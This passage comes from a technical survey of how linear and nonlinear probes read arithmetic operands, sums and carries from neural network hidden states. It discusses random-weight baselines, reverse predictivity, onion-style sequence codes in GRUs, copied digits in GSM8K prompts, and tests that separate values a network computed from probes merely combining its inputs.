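| Total carry depth | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.943 | 0.992 |

Probing only the trained model for $n$ mod 16, the remainder after dividing by 16, could wrongly suggest that the model had learned modular arithmetic. In base 8, this remainder depends only on the last digit and on whether the digit before it is odd. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8. Its last digit is 5 and the digit before it is odd, so the remainder is 5 + 8 = 13. A linear classifier can find the remainder by giving each candidate one point if the last digit fits and another if the second-to-last digit fits. This also works on the random encoder, which preserves enough about both digits that training has no room to improve the score.

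The leading digit of $T(n)$ depends on several digits of $n$ in combination. In base 8, 256 is written 400 and 257 is written 401. Since 400 is even, it becomes 200, while 401 is odd and becomes 1404, so changing the last digit from 0 to 1 lowers the leading digit of the output from 2 to 1. For 128 and 129, written 200 and 201, the outputs are 100 and 604, and the same change raises the leading digit from 1 to 6. A linear classifier on the raw digits adds a separate contribution from each digit, so changing the last digit shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the first digit is, and the classifier reaches only 0.607.

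The random encoder's layers combine the digits nonlinearly, so some entries of its states happen to depend on useful combinations. The classifier reaches 0.852 by using these entries, which is nearly two thirds of the way from the raw digits' score to the fully trained encoder's. We can attribute the remaining rise, from 0.852 to 0.995, to learning.

Even a score above both baselines does not show that the network can do the task. The classifier predicted the leading digit with an accuracy of 0.939 at step 2,000, but the model only began to do the task correctly on new numbers around step 44,000.

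Training made the largest difference when labelled data was scarce, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. Classifiers could read the leading digit from a trained encoder after a few hundred labelled numbers, and did worse on a random encoder at every amount tested. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also froze an encoder that had trained on 1,000 numbers and trained a new decoder on its output. A decoder trained on 1,000 numbers reached 96% accuracy on new numbers, compared with 27% on a random encoder. With 50,000 numbers, the decoder was just as accurate on the random encoder.

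An untrained copy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, showed the same pattern. At the last input token, linear classifiers recovered the last digit perfectly and $n$ mod 16 well above chance. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the classifiers recovered both perfectly.

A baseline is an estimate that varies between runs. In *Excess Separability* (2026), Braun tested whether probes can detect that a language model saw benchmark questions during training. The two sets of questions he compared also differed as text, so Braun subtracted a baseline for that difference. Across random splits of the data, this baseline varied more than the random-label results used for comparison. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$. When an operand probe does only a few points better on a trained network than on an untrained one, it is worth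 repeating the comparison with several sets of random weights.

### Why random weights go so far

The success of random encoders has a general explanation, which Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, set out using results on random features. Suppose that each entry of a state is a function $\psi_\omega$ of the input $x$ with random parameters $\omega$. Suppose also that the value $z$ we want to read is a weighted average over all the entries that could occur, where $\beta(\omega)$ is the weight of each:

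$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$$

For suitable random entries, almost any smooth function of the input has this form, at least approximately. A network of width $d$ contains only $d$ of the possible entries, but the average of a random sample approximates the full average. A linear probe can compute that sample average by applying the same weights. Averaged over the random draw of entries, its mean squared error is at most

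$$\frac{K^2R^2}{d}$$

Here $K$ is the largest absolute value an entry can take, and $R$ bounds the typical size of the weights, which is larger for less regular functions. It follows that the error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$d \geq \frac{K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

If $K$ and $R$ are both 1, a width of 2,000 guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. If $R$ is 2, the guarantee requires a width of 8,000.

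Whether a value is regular enough depends on the form of the input. If a network receives a number as a magnitude, the last digit jumps from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten and is hard to build from smooth random functions. If the network receives the digits as tokens, the last digit is one of the inputs. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and a probe may need very many examples to find them. This is consistent with the poor results of untrained networks when labels are scarce.

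In a simulation with two underlying values, Kutluozen and colleagues found that an untrained network needed to be only about 100 units wide for a probe to reach an R² near 1. Realistic tasks can require wider networks. The researchers also probed DINOv3, a vision transformer with 768 entries per state, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy.

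That comparison used the same ridge penalty for both networks. The untrained states vary less, so the probe needs larger weights to decode the value from them, and the penalty restricts it more. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 0.66. An operand study that uses one penalty for both networks could likewise overstate the importance of training.

### Information and ease of extraction

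Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in one sense, probing cannot reveal anything about a network at all. They treat it as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ before we see the state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. A network computes its states from the input $S$, and no computation can add information about $T$ that the input lacks, so $I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$. If different inputs always lead to different states, we can in principle recover the input from the states, so $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

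A digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and the prompt determines it completely. Any network whose hidden state is different for every prompt therefore holds all 3.32 bits, even if it is untrained. A perfect probe would always recover the digit from such a network, so its score would reflect only the data. This is the argument for using complex probes, since a weaker probe only underestimates the information.

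Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that states stay distinct is less safe in a recurrent network, whose state has a fixed size. A network that kept only a running total would be in the same state after 3 + 5 as after 5 + 3, and no probe could tell which number came first. If a network could merge inputs this way, finding the first operand in its state would be informative, because the network could have lost it. Networks with continuous states rarely merge two inputs exactly, but limited numerical precision, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside, can erase an operand whose effect on the state has become small enough.

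Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from measuring mutual information. They compared the states of multilingual BERT, a transformer that processes the whole sentence, with word vectors that ignore context. They argue that BERT's states hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word alone does. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT's states than from the word vectors. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data.

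The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a limited kind of probe can extract a value, not how much information the state contains. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a reasonable aim and call for a precise definition of ease of extraction. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes one that accounts for the amount of data available and allows for imperfect probes. Description length serves a similar purpose.

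On this view, the baselines show how much training contributes to a linear probe's ability to read a value. Training may contribute nothing for an operand copied from the prompt, because the network's random starting weights may already keep the digit readable. The trained network may still depend on that digit. For a sum or a carry, the comparison also has to account for what a probe can calculate from copied operands.

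### Predicting the state from the value

A probe with perfect accuracy may rely on a tiny part of the hidden state. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the state a value accounts for, by fitting a regression in the opposite direction. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers predict the units of an artificial network from recorded brain activity as well as the other way round, as in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026). Kutluozen and colleagues apply it to probing. They predict the whole state $h$ from the value $z$ and calculate the share of the state's variance that the predictions explain:

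$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h \rVert^2}$$

The weights $W$ and the constant $\mu$ minimise the error. The two-unit network from earlier, with $h_1 = b + 0.5a$ and $h_2 = b + 0.2a$, shows how the two directions can differ. A probe can recover both operands exactly, so each has an ordinary R² of 1. If the operands are independent and both have variance 1, the state has a total variance of 1.25 + 1.04 = 2.29. The first operand contributes 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the second contributes 2. Reverse predictivity is therefore 0.13 for $a$ and 0.87 for $b$.

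A single value can explain variance along only one direction, so its reverse predictivity cannot exceed the share of the variance along the direction in which the states vary most. This ceiling is 0.98 in the two-unit network but may be far lower in a language model, whose states vary in many directions. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the score alongside the ceiling.

In their simulation, two networks with 1,024 units were trained to report two underlying values through a linear output layer. The ordinary R² was 1.000 for both, and close to 1 for an untrained network of the same size. But reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for the one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the untrained network. Reading a value from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. This may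 be why the values came to account for most of the variance in the state.

Results for real vision models are less clear. For the drawn scenes, reverse predictivity was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for its untrained copy, a much larger ratio than the one between their ordinary scores. All six vision transformers tested on these scenes scored higher than their untrained copies. On two standard sets of simple images, however, the trained model had more accurate probes but lower reverse predictivity than its untrained copy. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the most accurate probes but the lowest reverse predictivity. A low score may only mean that a model also represents many other things.

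Because the regression is linear, applying the measure to operands requires guessing how the state encodes them. Suppose a state holds only a digit, encoded as a point on a circle. Reverse predictivity is only 0.32 if we predict the state from the digit as a number from 0 to 9, but it is 1 if we use the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark had to make such a guess when they fitted a helix to GPT-J's hidden states.

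## Does a low score show that the value is absent?

A linear probe can fail on a value that the hidden state contains. This can happen because no weighted sum of the state's entries gives the value, or because the value changes the state so little that the effects of the rest of the input hide it. Hupkes and colleagues treated the low score for the recursive subtotal as a sign that their GRU did not hold it, but either of these causes could also produce a low score.

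### Two digits in one unit

Suppose a network has a single unit and stores two independent digits, $a$ and $b$, as

$$h = 10a + b$$

After reading 5 and 3, the unit holds 53. We can recover both digits exactly, because $a$ is the number of whole tens in $h$ and $b$ is the remainder. A linear regression can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant. If each digit has variance $\sigma^2$, then $h$ has variance $101\sigma^2$, and the best possible scores are

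$$R^2_a = \frac{(10\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 101\sigma^2} = \frac{100}{101}, \qquad R^2_b = \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 101\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{101}$$

The two scores add up to 1, the memory capacity of a single unit, and $a$ takes nearly all of it because it moves the unit ten times as far. If all ten digits are equally common, the best linear predictions are

$$\hat{a} = 4.5 + \frac{10(h - 49.5)}{101}, \qquad \hat{b} = 4.5 + \frac{h - 49.5}{101}$$

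For $h = 53$ they give 4.85 and 4.53. Rounding $\hat{a}$ gives the right digit for all hundred pairs, but $\hat{b}$ always stays between 4.01 and 4.99, so it is hardly better than guessing the mean. A linear classifier does not help much, since its accuracy for $b$ is at most 19%. With only one unit to read, it can assign each digit to just one unbroken range of $h$, while the values of $b$ repeat every ten steps.

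The encoding is linear, since $h$ is a weighted sum of the two digits, but the decoding has to be nonlinear. For example, a probe that first computes the sine and cosine of $2\pi h/10$ can read $b$ perfectly, because $10a$ only adds whole turns to the angle.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often overlook this distinction in language models. A model may store each concept as a direction and fit far more concepts than its hidden state has entries, as long as few are active at once. Nonlinear methods can exploit that sparsity better than a linear probe can. For a million concepts with a hundred active at a time, the paper estimates that nonlinear decoding requires about 920 entries and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical hidden state has 4,096 entries, which falls between the two. These estimates are rough because the formulas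 behind them ignore constant factors. Crowding also does not always rule out linear decoding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Sequences stored by order of magnitude

Trained networks can learn a code much like $10a + b$. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each output token became the network's next input. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of new sequences without error. The next smallest repeated 97%, and the rest, with up to 1,024 units, repeated all of them.

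Everything a network knows about the sequence at the end of reading has to be in its hidden state. Csordás and colleagues fitted probes to that state and also tried to replace tokens inside it. The table gives the share of successes for each network size:

| | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe (small neural network) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
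| Replacing a token's directions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Replacing directions for pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replacing a token at its scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 64 units, both probes failed on a state from which the network could repeat nearly every sequence. The probe scores seem to count whole sequences, since guessing a single token would succeed one time in 30. A linear probe that got 60% of the tokens right could get only 1% of nine-token sequences right, so the low scores don't show whether the linear probe could read some of the tokens.

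Csordás and colleagues first tested whether the networks stored the token at each position in its own set of directions. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated entries to positions. They could then replace the entries for the first and third positions in the state for "x d y c" with those from "b q a r", and check whether the network output "b d a c". This worked in the two largest networks. Assigning entries to pairs of neighbouring tokens also worked with 256 units and about half the time with 128, but neither method worked in the two smallest networks.

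The gates' behavior suggested another explanation. In a network with 64 units, the gates that let new input into the state closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed abruptly at different positions, which preserved a separate entry for each token.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of the gradual pattern:

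$$h = x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.16x_3 + \dots$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for the $j$th token, and a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. The first token's vector dominates the state, so the output layer can identify that token. When the network receives the token back as input, it subtracts the token's vector, which leaves the second token's vector as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer after another.

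They tested the idea on the trained GRUs by learning one vector $e$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position, which could shrink exponentially along the sequence. To replace token A with token B at position $j$, they added

$$s_j \odot (e_B - e_A)$$

to the state. The 64-unit networks then output the edited sequence 87% of the time. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, success fell to 21%. They also built a probe that finds the dominant token, subtracts it at its scale and repeats. It decoded 97% of the sequences from the 64-unit networks.

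These edits also worked in the largest networks, which store tokens linearly, so their success does not show that a network lacks a linear code. The evidence that the small networks lack one is that linear edits and probes failed on them. Csordás and colleagues checked that linear edits can work at this size by training 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs as input. In those networks, replacing the directions for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, and the linear probe decoded 89% of the sequences. The small networks therefore used magnitudes only when feedback from their outputs let them remove the stored tokens one at a time.

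A code like this suits repeating a list in order, but Csordás and colleagues note that it can't give access to tokens in an arbitrary order. It would be less useful to a network that needs both operands at once. If a network stored operands this way, a linear probe should read the earliest one best, the reverse of what happens in a memory that decays.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, found a simpler-looking code in GRUs that reproduce sequences of up to six digits. They approximated each 60-entry state with a sum of vectors, one for each digit in its position, and passed the sum to the network's original decoder. When they described each position by its distance from both ends, the decoder reproduced over 99% of the sequences. But the onion code is also a sum with one term per token, so this result shows that the GRUs stored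 the digits additively but doesn't settle whether a linear probe could read each one.

### A copied digit in a word problem

An operand can be hard to read even if the network stores it in a simple form. Merin showed this in two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, and two standard transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contained four solved problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, followed by a new question and the word "Answer:". The probe had to read the last digit of a number in the new question from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

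Merin's standard probe is a logistic classifier trained on the 256 directions in which the hidden state varies most and tested on kinds of problem not seen in training. In Ouro-1.4B, it identified a digit perfectly at the digit's own token but did no better than chance from the third token after it onwards. The usual interpretation would be that the model does not carry the digit to the end of the prompt.

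To test this, Merin made families of ten copies of a question, identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. The 137 families were based on 77 questions. Merin subtracted each family's average state from its ten states, then trained the same kind of probe on the differences and tested it on differences from new kinds of problem, as before.

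The accuracies below are ranges over loops or layers, with averages in brackets. Guessing would give 0.10. The last two columns give the best result from any state in a later experiment, which trained ordinary probes on far more questions.

| Model | Family average subtracted | Standard probe | Single prompts, 5,249 training questions | Single prompts, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
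| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 (0.79) | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 (0.88) | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 (0.85) | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The digit was therefore present at the end of the prompt in all four models. Subtraction helps because the question as a whole changes the state much more than the digit does. As a simplification, write the state for question $q$ and digit $d$ as

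$$h_{q,d} = c_q + v_d$$

The average over the ten digits is $c_q + \bar{v}$, so subtracting it removes the question's contribution and leaves $v_d - \bar{v}$. The unit with $h = 10a + b$ works the same way if $a$ stands for the question and $b$ for the digit. With $a$ fixed at 5, the ten values run from 50 to 59 and average 54.5. Subtracting the average leaves $b - 4.5$, from which a linear probe can read $b$ perfectly. In this example, $b$ contributes 1% as much variance as $10a$, which is a realistic proportion. After Ouro-1.4B's last loop, the digit accounted for about 1% as much variance as the questions did, even within the directions that carry the digit.

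A language model's state has many more entries, and a probe can use some of them to estimate and cancel the question's contribution. Merin calculated that a linear decoder could reach 0.75 to 0.92 in Ouro-1.4B if new questions varied in the same ways as the training questions. The same decoder reached only 0.17 to 0.21, so new questions must also move the state in ways the training questions did not.

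More varied training data should then help, and it did, to a limited extent. The best result, 0.52, came from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer of that model exceeded 0.29. The final doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on GSM8K questions and 0.014 to 0.018 on questions from Orca-Math, which supplied most of the extra data. Merin concludes that the digit is much harder to read from a single prompt than its presence would suggest, but does not conclude that reading it is impossible.

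Subtracting the family average tests whether the value is present, but we can't use it to decode a new prompt. To calculate the average, we need the states for versions of the prompt with the other nine digits, and we can only make those versions if we already know where the digit is and can change it. Subtracting the state for just one fixed alternative digit also helped a good deal, giving accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90.

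Merin's probes work on new kinds of problem, which requires a digit to leave a similar trace in different questions. This is stronger evidence than a difference in later states, which almost any change to a prompt produces. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on numbers that the problem needed could also decode numbers in an added, irrelevant sentence, with 0.78 to 0.97 accuracy.

Merin also tested whether the digit is hard to read because it shares its directions with unusually many other things. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the digit with one of ten random words changed the state along directions shared with about as many other things as the digit's. But the words changed the state more than the digit did, and the standard probe identified them with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74. The small size of the digit's trace therefore explains most of the difficulty in that model. In Ouro-2.6B, the words also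 changed the state along directions shared with fewer other things, so both the small trace and the shared directions made the digit hard to read.

The same account explains why operands are so easy to read in bare additions. Prompts such as "What is 247 plus 580?" differ only in their numbers, so no variation in the surrounding text obscures the operands. A probing study that uses one fixed template may therefore greatly overestimate how readable operands are in ordinary text.

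### When a more flexible probe helps

A more flexible probe did not by itself solve either of the harder cases, although a nonlinear probe is the obvious remedy for $10a + b$. In the 64-unit GRUs, a general-purpose neural network decoded only 4% of the sequences, while the probe designed for the onion code decoded 97%. For Merin's copied digit, a small neural network trained on the original set of questions scored 0.11 to 0.17 in Ouro-1.4B and about 0.10 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, no better than the standard probe. Although this network could combine the entries in more ways, it had no better way to learn how new questions would change them.

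A probe designed for a particular number encoding has the opposite weakness, because the model may use a different encoding. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their sinusoidal probe depends on prior knowledge of how a model represents numbers. Its failure on OLMo 2 32B is therefore not evidence that the model represents numbers imprecisely.

Low scores from a probe that usually works can be more informative. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model got 17.6% of additions wrong when they involved one of the four numbers the sinusoidal probe misread, compared with 2.6% of additions in general. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings until the probe could read them, the error rate on those additions fell to 13.0%. The test was small, but it suggests that the probe's errors reflected real flaws in how the model represented those numbers.

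Flexible probes can also reveal that a researcher has chosen the wrong target. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It reports that linear probes for the contents of each square (black, white or empty) did poorly, while a small neural network probe did much better. The neural probe had almost no advantage when the transformer's weights were random, so its flexibility did not explain the improvement. This seemed to show that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

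Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the probe linear but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%, slightly above the neural network probe's 98.7% on the original labels. The original label is the product of the new label and a value for whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$, and a linear probe can read $m$ and $t$ separately but cannot multiply them.

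*How High Is 0.6?*, a later paper from 2026, found that even the 75% was less informative than it looked. It compared the probes with a baseline that uses where players placed discs but ignores the captures that change a disc's colour. Adding the hidden state to this baseline did not improve predictions of black and white discs, but it improved predictions of the current player's and the opponent's discs by 18 percentage points.

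### Which nonlinear probes to allow

A sufficiently flexible probe can find almost anything, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same problem. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers usually look for a map from its hidden states to the algorithm's variables, then change the variables through that map and check the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. On a sentence-completion task, they obtained a perfect match even for language models with random weights.

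That result means that a successful intervention shows little if the map behind it is unrestricted. It does not undermine the onion edits, which use only one vector per token and four parameters per unit to set the scales. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough later in training, so the complexity of the map a network needs is informative.

One practical compromise is to increase the probe's flexibility in steps. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 study of what each layer retains about its input, uses a linear main decoder. Larger decoders start from the linear solution and add a neural network of increasing width. The study also fits the same decoders to shuffled targets to measure how much they can learn without any real structure in the data.

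Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a more principled restriction. They consider two models that give identical scores to every possible output on every input. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the models' final hidden states can differ only by an affine change of coordinates:

$$h' = Ah + c$$

Here $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. Such a change can rotate, stretch or shift the states without affecting what the model does. Lee and Kondor argue that it should not affect what a family of probes can read either. Linear probes meet this condition, because any weighted sum of the entries of $h$ is also a weighted sum of the entries of $h'$, plus a constant. Probes restricted to a few individual entries do not meet it, because a rotation can spread the information in those entries over the whole state.

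Lee and Kondor also require every probe in the family to be a weighted combination of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the probes must then be polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Probes of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of entries, which the black and white labels in Othello require. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor embedded two values, each 1 or −1, in a 64-entry state and trained probes to tell whether the values were equal. Linear probes were right half the time, while quadratic probes were always right because the product of the two values is 1 exactly when they match.

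A full quadratic probe on a state with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million weights for each output, so Lee and Kondor prefer a restricted version that multiplies two linear readouts. They used it on small language models to judge whether a verb agrees with its subject, starting from the scores of linear probes at the two words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the restricted probe scored 0.90 to 0.96 and a linear combination scored 0.73 to 0.76. The full quadratic probe overfitted and scored 0.82 to 0.87.

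The case for polynomials is weaker for operand probes. Lee and Kondor derive the relevant changes of coordinates from the final layer and leave open which ones matter deeper in a network, where researchers usually look for operands. The requirement of a finite set of functions excludes neural network probes. Affine changes alone would not exclude them, because the first layer of such a probe can absorb the change. Even a linear probe can depend on the coordinates if it is fitted with a ridge penalty, because stretching the state changes which weights the penalty restricts.

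The proposal also leaves the choice of degree to the researcher. A quadratic probe could multiply two operands that a state holds separately, so its success would not show that the network had computed their product. It would also fail to recover $b$ from $h = 10a + b$. As $h$ goes from 0 to 99, $b$ rises from 0 to 9 ten times and falls back to 0 nine times, and a polynomial needs a degree of at least 19 to change direction 18 times.

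## Did the network compute the value, or is the probe reading the inputs?

A quadratic probe can multiply two operands, and a linear probe can add them. If a probe reads 8 from the hidden state at "3 + 5 =", the network may have computed the sum, or the state may hold only the 3 and the 5 and the probe may have added them. Comparing the probe's score with its score on an untrained network doesn't show which happened, because training can make the sum easier to read just by making the operands easier to read.

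### How a probe adds

Recall that adding the probe weights for two operands gives weights for their sum. If $a = u \cdot h$ and $b = v \cdot h$ for a hidden state $h$, then

$$a + b = (u + v) \cdot h$$

By the same argument, $u - v$ reads the difference, and other weights read $2a + 7b$ or any other weighted sum.

The two-unit memory from earlier, with $h_1 = b + 0.5a$ and $h_2 = b + 0.2a$, is a numerical example of this. The probe weights for the sum are 8/3 and −5/3. After the inputs 3 and 5, the units hold 6.5 and 5.6, and the probe's output is 17.33 − 9.33 = 8. The weights 4 and −5 give the difference, 26 − 28 = −2. The probe outputs both values even though the network has no arithmetic task and its old inputs only decay.

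A regression can even read the sum well when it reads one of the operands badly. The one-unit memory, $h = b + 0.5a$, has an R² of only 0.2 for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$. For the sum and the difference, the scores are

$$R^2_{a+b} = \frac{(1.5\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2 \cdot 1.25\sigma^2} = 0.9, \qquad R^2_{a-b} = \frac{(0.5\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2 \cdot 1.25\sigma^2} = 0.1$$

A probe of this unit would recover the sum nearly perfectly and the difference hardly at all. This is weaker evidence of addition than it seems, because a decaying memory favours sums even when the problem asks for a difference. This objection applies less to the running total in Hupkes and colleagues' GRU, because minus signs and brackets determine whether each number is added or subtracted, and a plain decaying memory ignores both.

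### Remainders and carries

The last digit of a sum, $(a + b) \bmod 10$, is not a linear function of the operands. Suppose all hundred pairs of digits are equally common. If $a$ is 3, the last digit takes each value from 0 to 9 exactly once as $b$ runs from 0 to 9, and the same is true for every other value of $a$. Knowing one operand alone does not help predict the last digit, so the best linear regression on the two operands has an R² of 0.

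A logistic classifier does no better if the state holds only a copy of each operand. The score it gives each candidate digit $k$ must have the form $f_k(a) + g_k(b)$. If all these terms are zero, every digit has a probability of 0.1. Across the ten pairs with $a = 3$, for example, each digit's probabilities then sum to 1, which matches the one pair that has that digit as its answer. Changing any single weight therefore brings no improvement, and because the fitting problem is convex, no other weights fit better.

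A carry falls between these cases. A linear regression on the two digits explains two thirds of the variance in the carry, since larger digits carry more often, but it cannot reproduce the jump between sums of 9 and 10. A linear classifier can reproduce it by checking whether $(u + v) \cdot h$ exceeds 9.5, so a classifier that predicts the carry perfectly may be doing the addition itself.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition and probed its state at the end of prompts such as "372 + 158 =". The probes read the last digits of the two operands with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7%, where guessing gives 10%. The low score does not mean that the model could not add, since it got 94% of additions right on numbers of the lengths it had trained on.

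Adding training losses that pushed the hidden states to encode magnitudes, digit positions and carries raised the score for the sum to 84.8%. This rules out a state that holds only separate copies of the operands. But the probes covered the operands and the sum, not the difference, so we can't tell whether the state had come to represent the sum better than the difference.

### Readable by accident

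A linear probe can read the last digit of a sum if the network has combined the operands in almost any nonlinear way. Suppose the state contains the products of the two operands' circular features, where $\alpha = 2\pi a/10$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/10$. The earlier formula for $\cos(\alpha + \beta)$ subtracts the product of the sines from the product of the cosines. The formula for the difference adds the same two products:

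$$\cos(\alpha - \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Both cosines are weighted sums of these products, and the sines work similarly. A probe can therefore read $(a + b) \bmod 10$ and $(a - b) \bmod 10$ equally well from a network that has multiplied features without selecting addition or subtraction. In the extreme case, where the state has a separate direction for each of the hundred pairs of digits, a linear probe can read any function of the pair, including a table of random answers.

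Ordinary layers can produce such mixtures as a by-product. Take two features that are each 0 or 1. Their "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, is the same as $(a + b) \bmod 2$, and a linear probe cannot read it from the two features alone. But if a single neuron outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both features are 1, the exclusive or becomes readable as

$$a + b - 2\max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

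A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* suggests that neurons in language models that respond to two features naturally saturate when both are active, so each feature's effect on the activations depends on whether the other is present.

Merin found signs of generic mixing even in bare additions. When the looped model Ouro-1.4B read "What is A plus B?", a probe could identify the last digit of the sum with 0.71 accuracy before the answer began. A second study also tested the difference between A and B, which was easier to read than the sum.

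Researchers still treat a readable intermediate value as a sign that the model computed it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI, a model that reasons through six hidden vectors instead of written steps, on a chain of calculations modulo 50. A linear probe could read the intermediate result throughout those vectors, while the last input was mostly unreadable until the vectors ended. The paper concludes that the model forms the intermediate result before the answer. The modulus makes it hard for a linear probe to get that result from copies of the inputs alone, and the logit lens, which uses the model's own output layer, agreed with the probe. Ruling out generic mixing of the inputs would also require showing that the probe reads other combinations of them less well.

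### Testing for copies and mixtures

Merin proposed a series of tests to distinguish these possibilities. They use families of prompts that differ only in their operands, and first subtract each family's average state, as in the copied-digit experiment. In these tests the operands vary together, so the probe can test for a function of both.

The first test compares the probe's accuracy with a copy ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on one-hot codes of the inputs. A one-hot code is a list with a 1 for the digit that occurs and a 0 for every other digit. If a state only holds copies of the operands $a$ and $b$, it has the form $f(a) + g(b)$, so any linear score on it is a number that depends on $a$ plus a number that depends on $b$. A probe on the one-hot codes can learn exactly those numbers. Accuracy above the ceiling therefore means that the network has combined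 the operands, provided that the codes include every relevant input.

The copy ceiling is a form of conditional probing, which measures what a hidden state adds to a baseline $B$. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines this as

$$H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $Y$ is the value to predict, and $H_V$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that the chosen family of probes can reach. Both probes receive the baseline, so information in the state that the baseline already supplies adds nothing.

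Merin mostly probed for remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits. The sum and difference of two numbers $a$ and $b$ are either both even or both odd, because they differ by $2b$. A probe for the last digit could do better than chance on both by reading only whether the sum is even. A prime modulus such as 5 removes this shortcut.

The second test, the operation swap, uses pairs of problem families that differ only in whether they add or subtract. The three possibilities predict different results:

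| What the state holds | Problems that add | Problems that subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Neither remainder readable above the ceiling | Neither remainder readable above the ceiling |
| A generic mixture | Sum and difference both readable | Sum and difference both readable |
| A computed value | Sum more readable | Difference more readable |

To measure this, let $D_+$ be the sum's lead over the difference in problems that add, and $D_-$ the difference's lead over the sum in problems that subtract. The statistic is their average:

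$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

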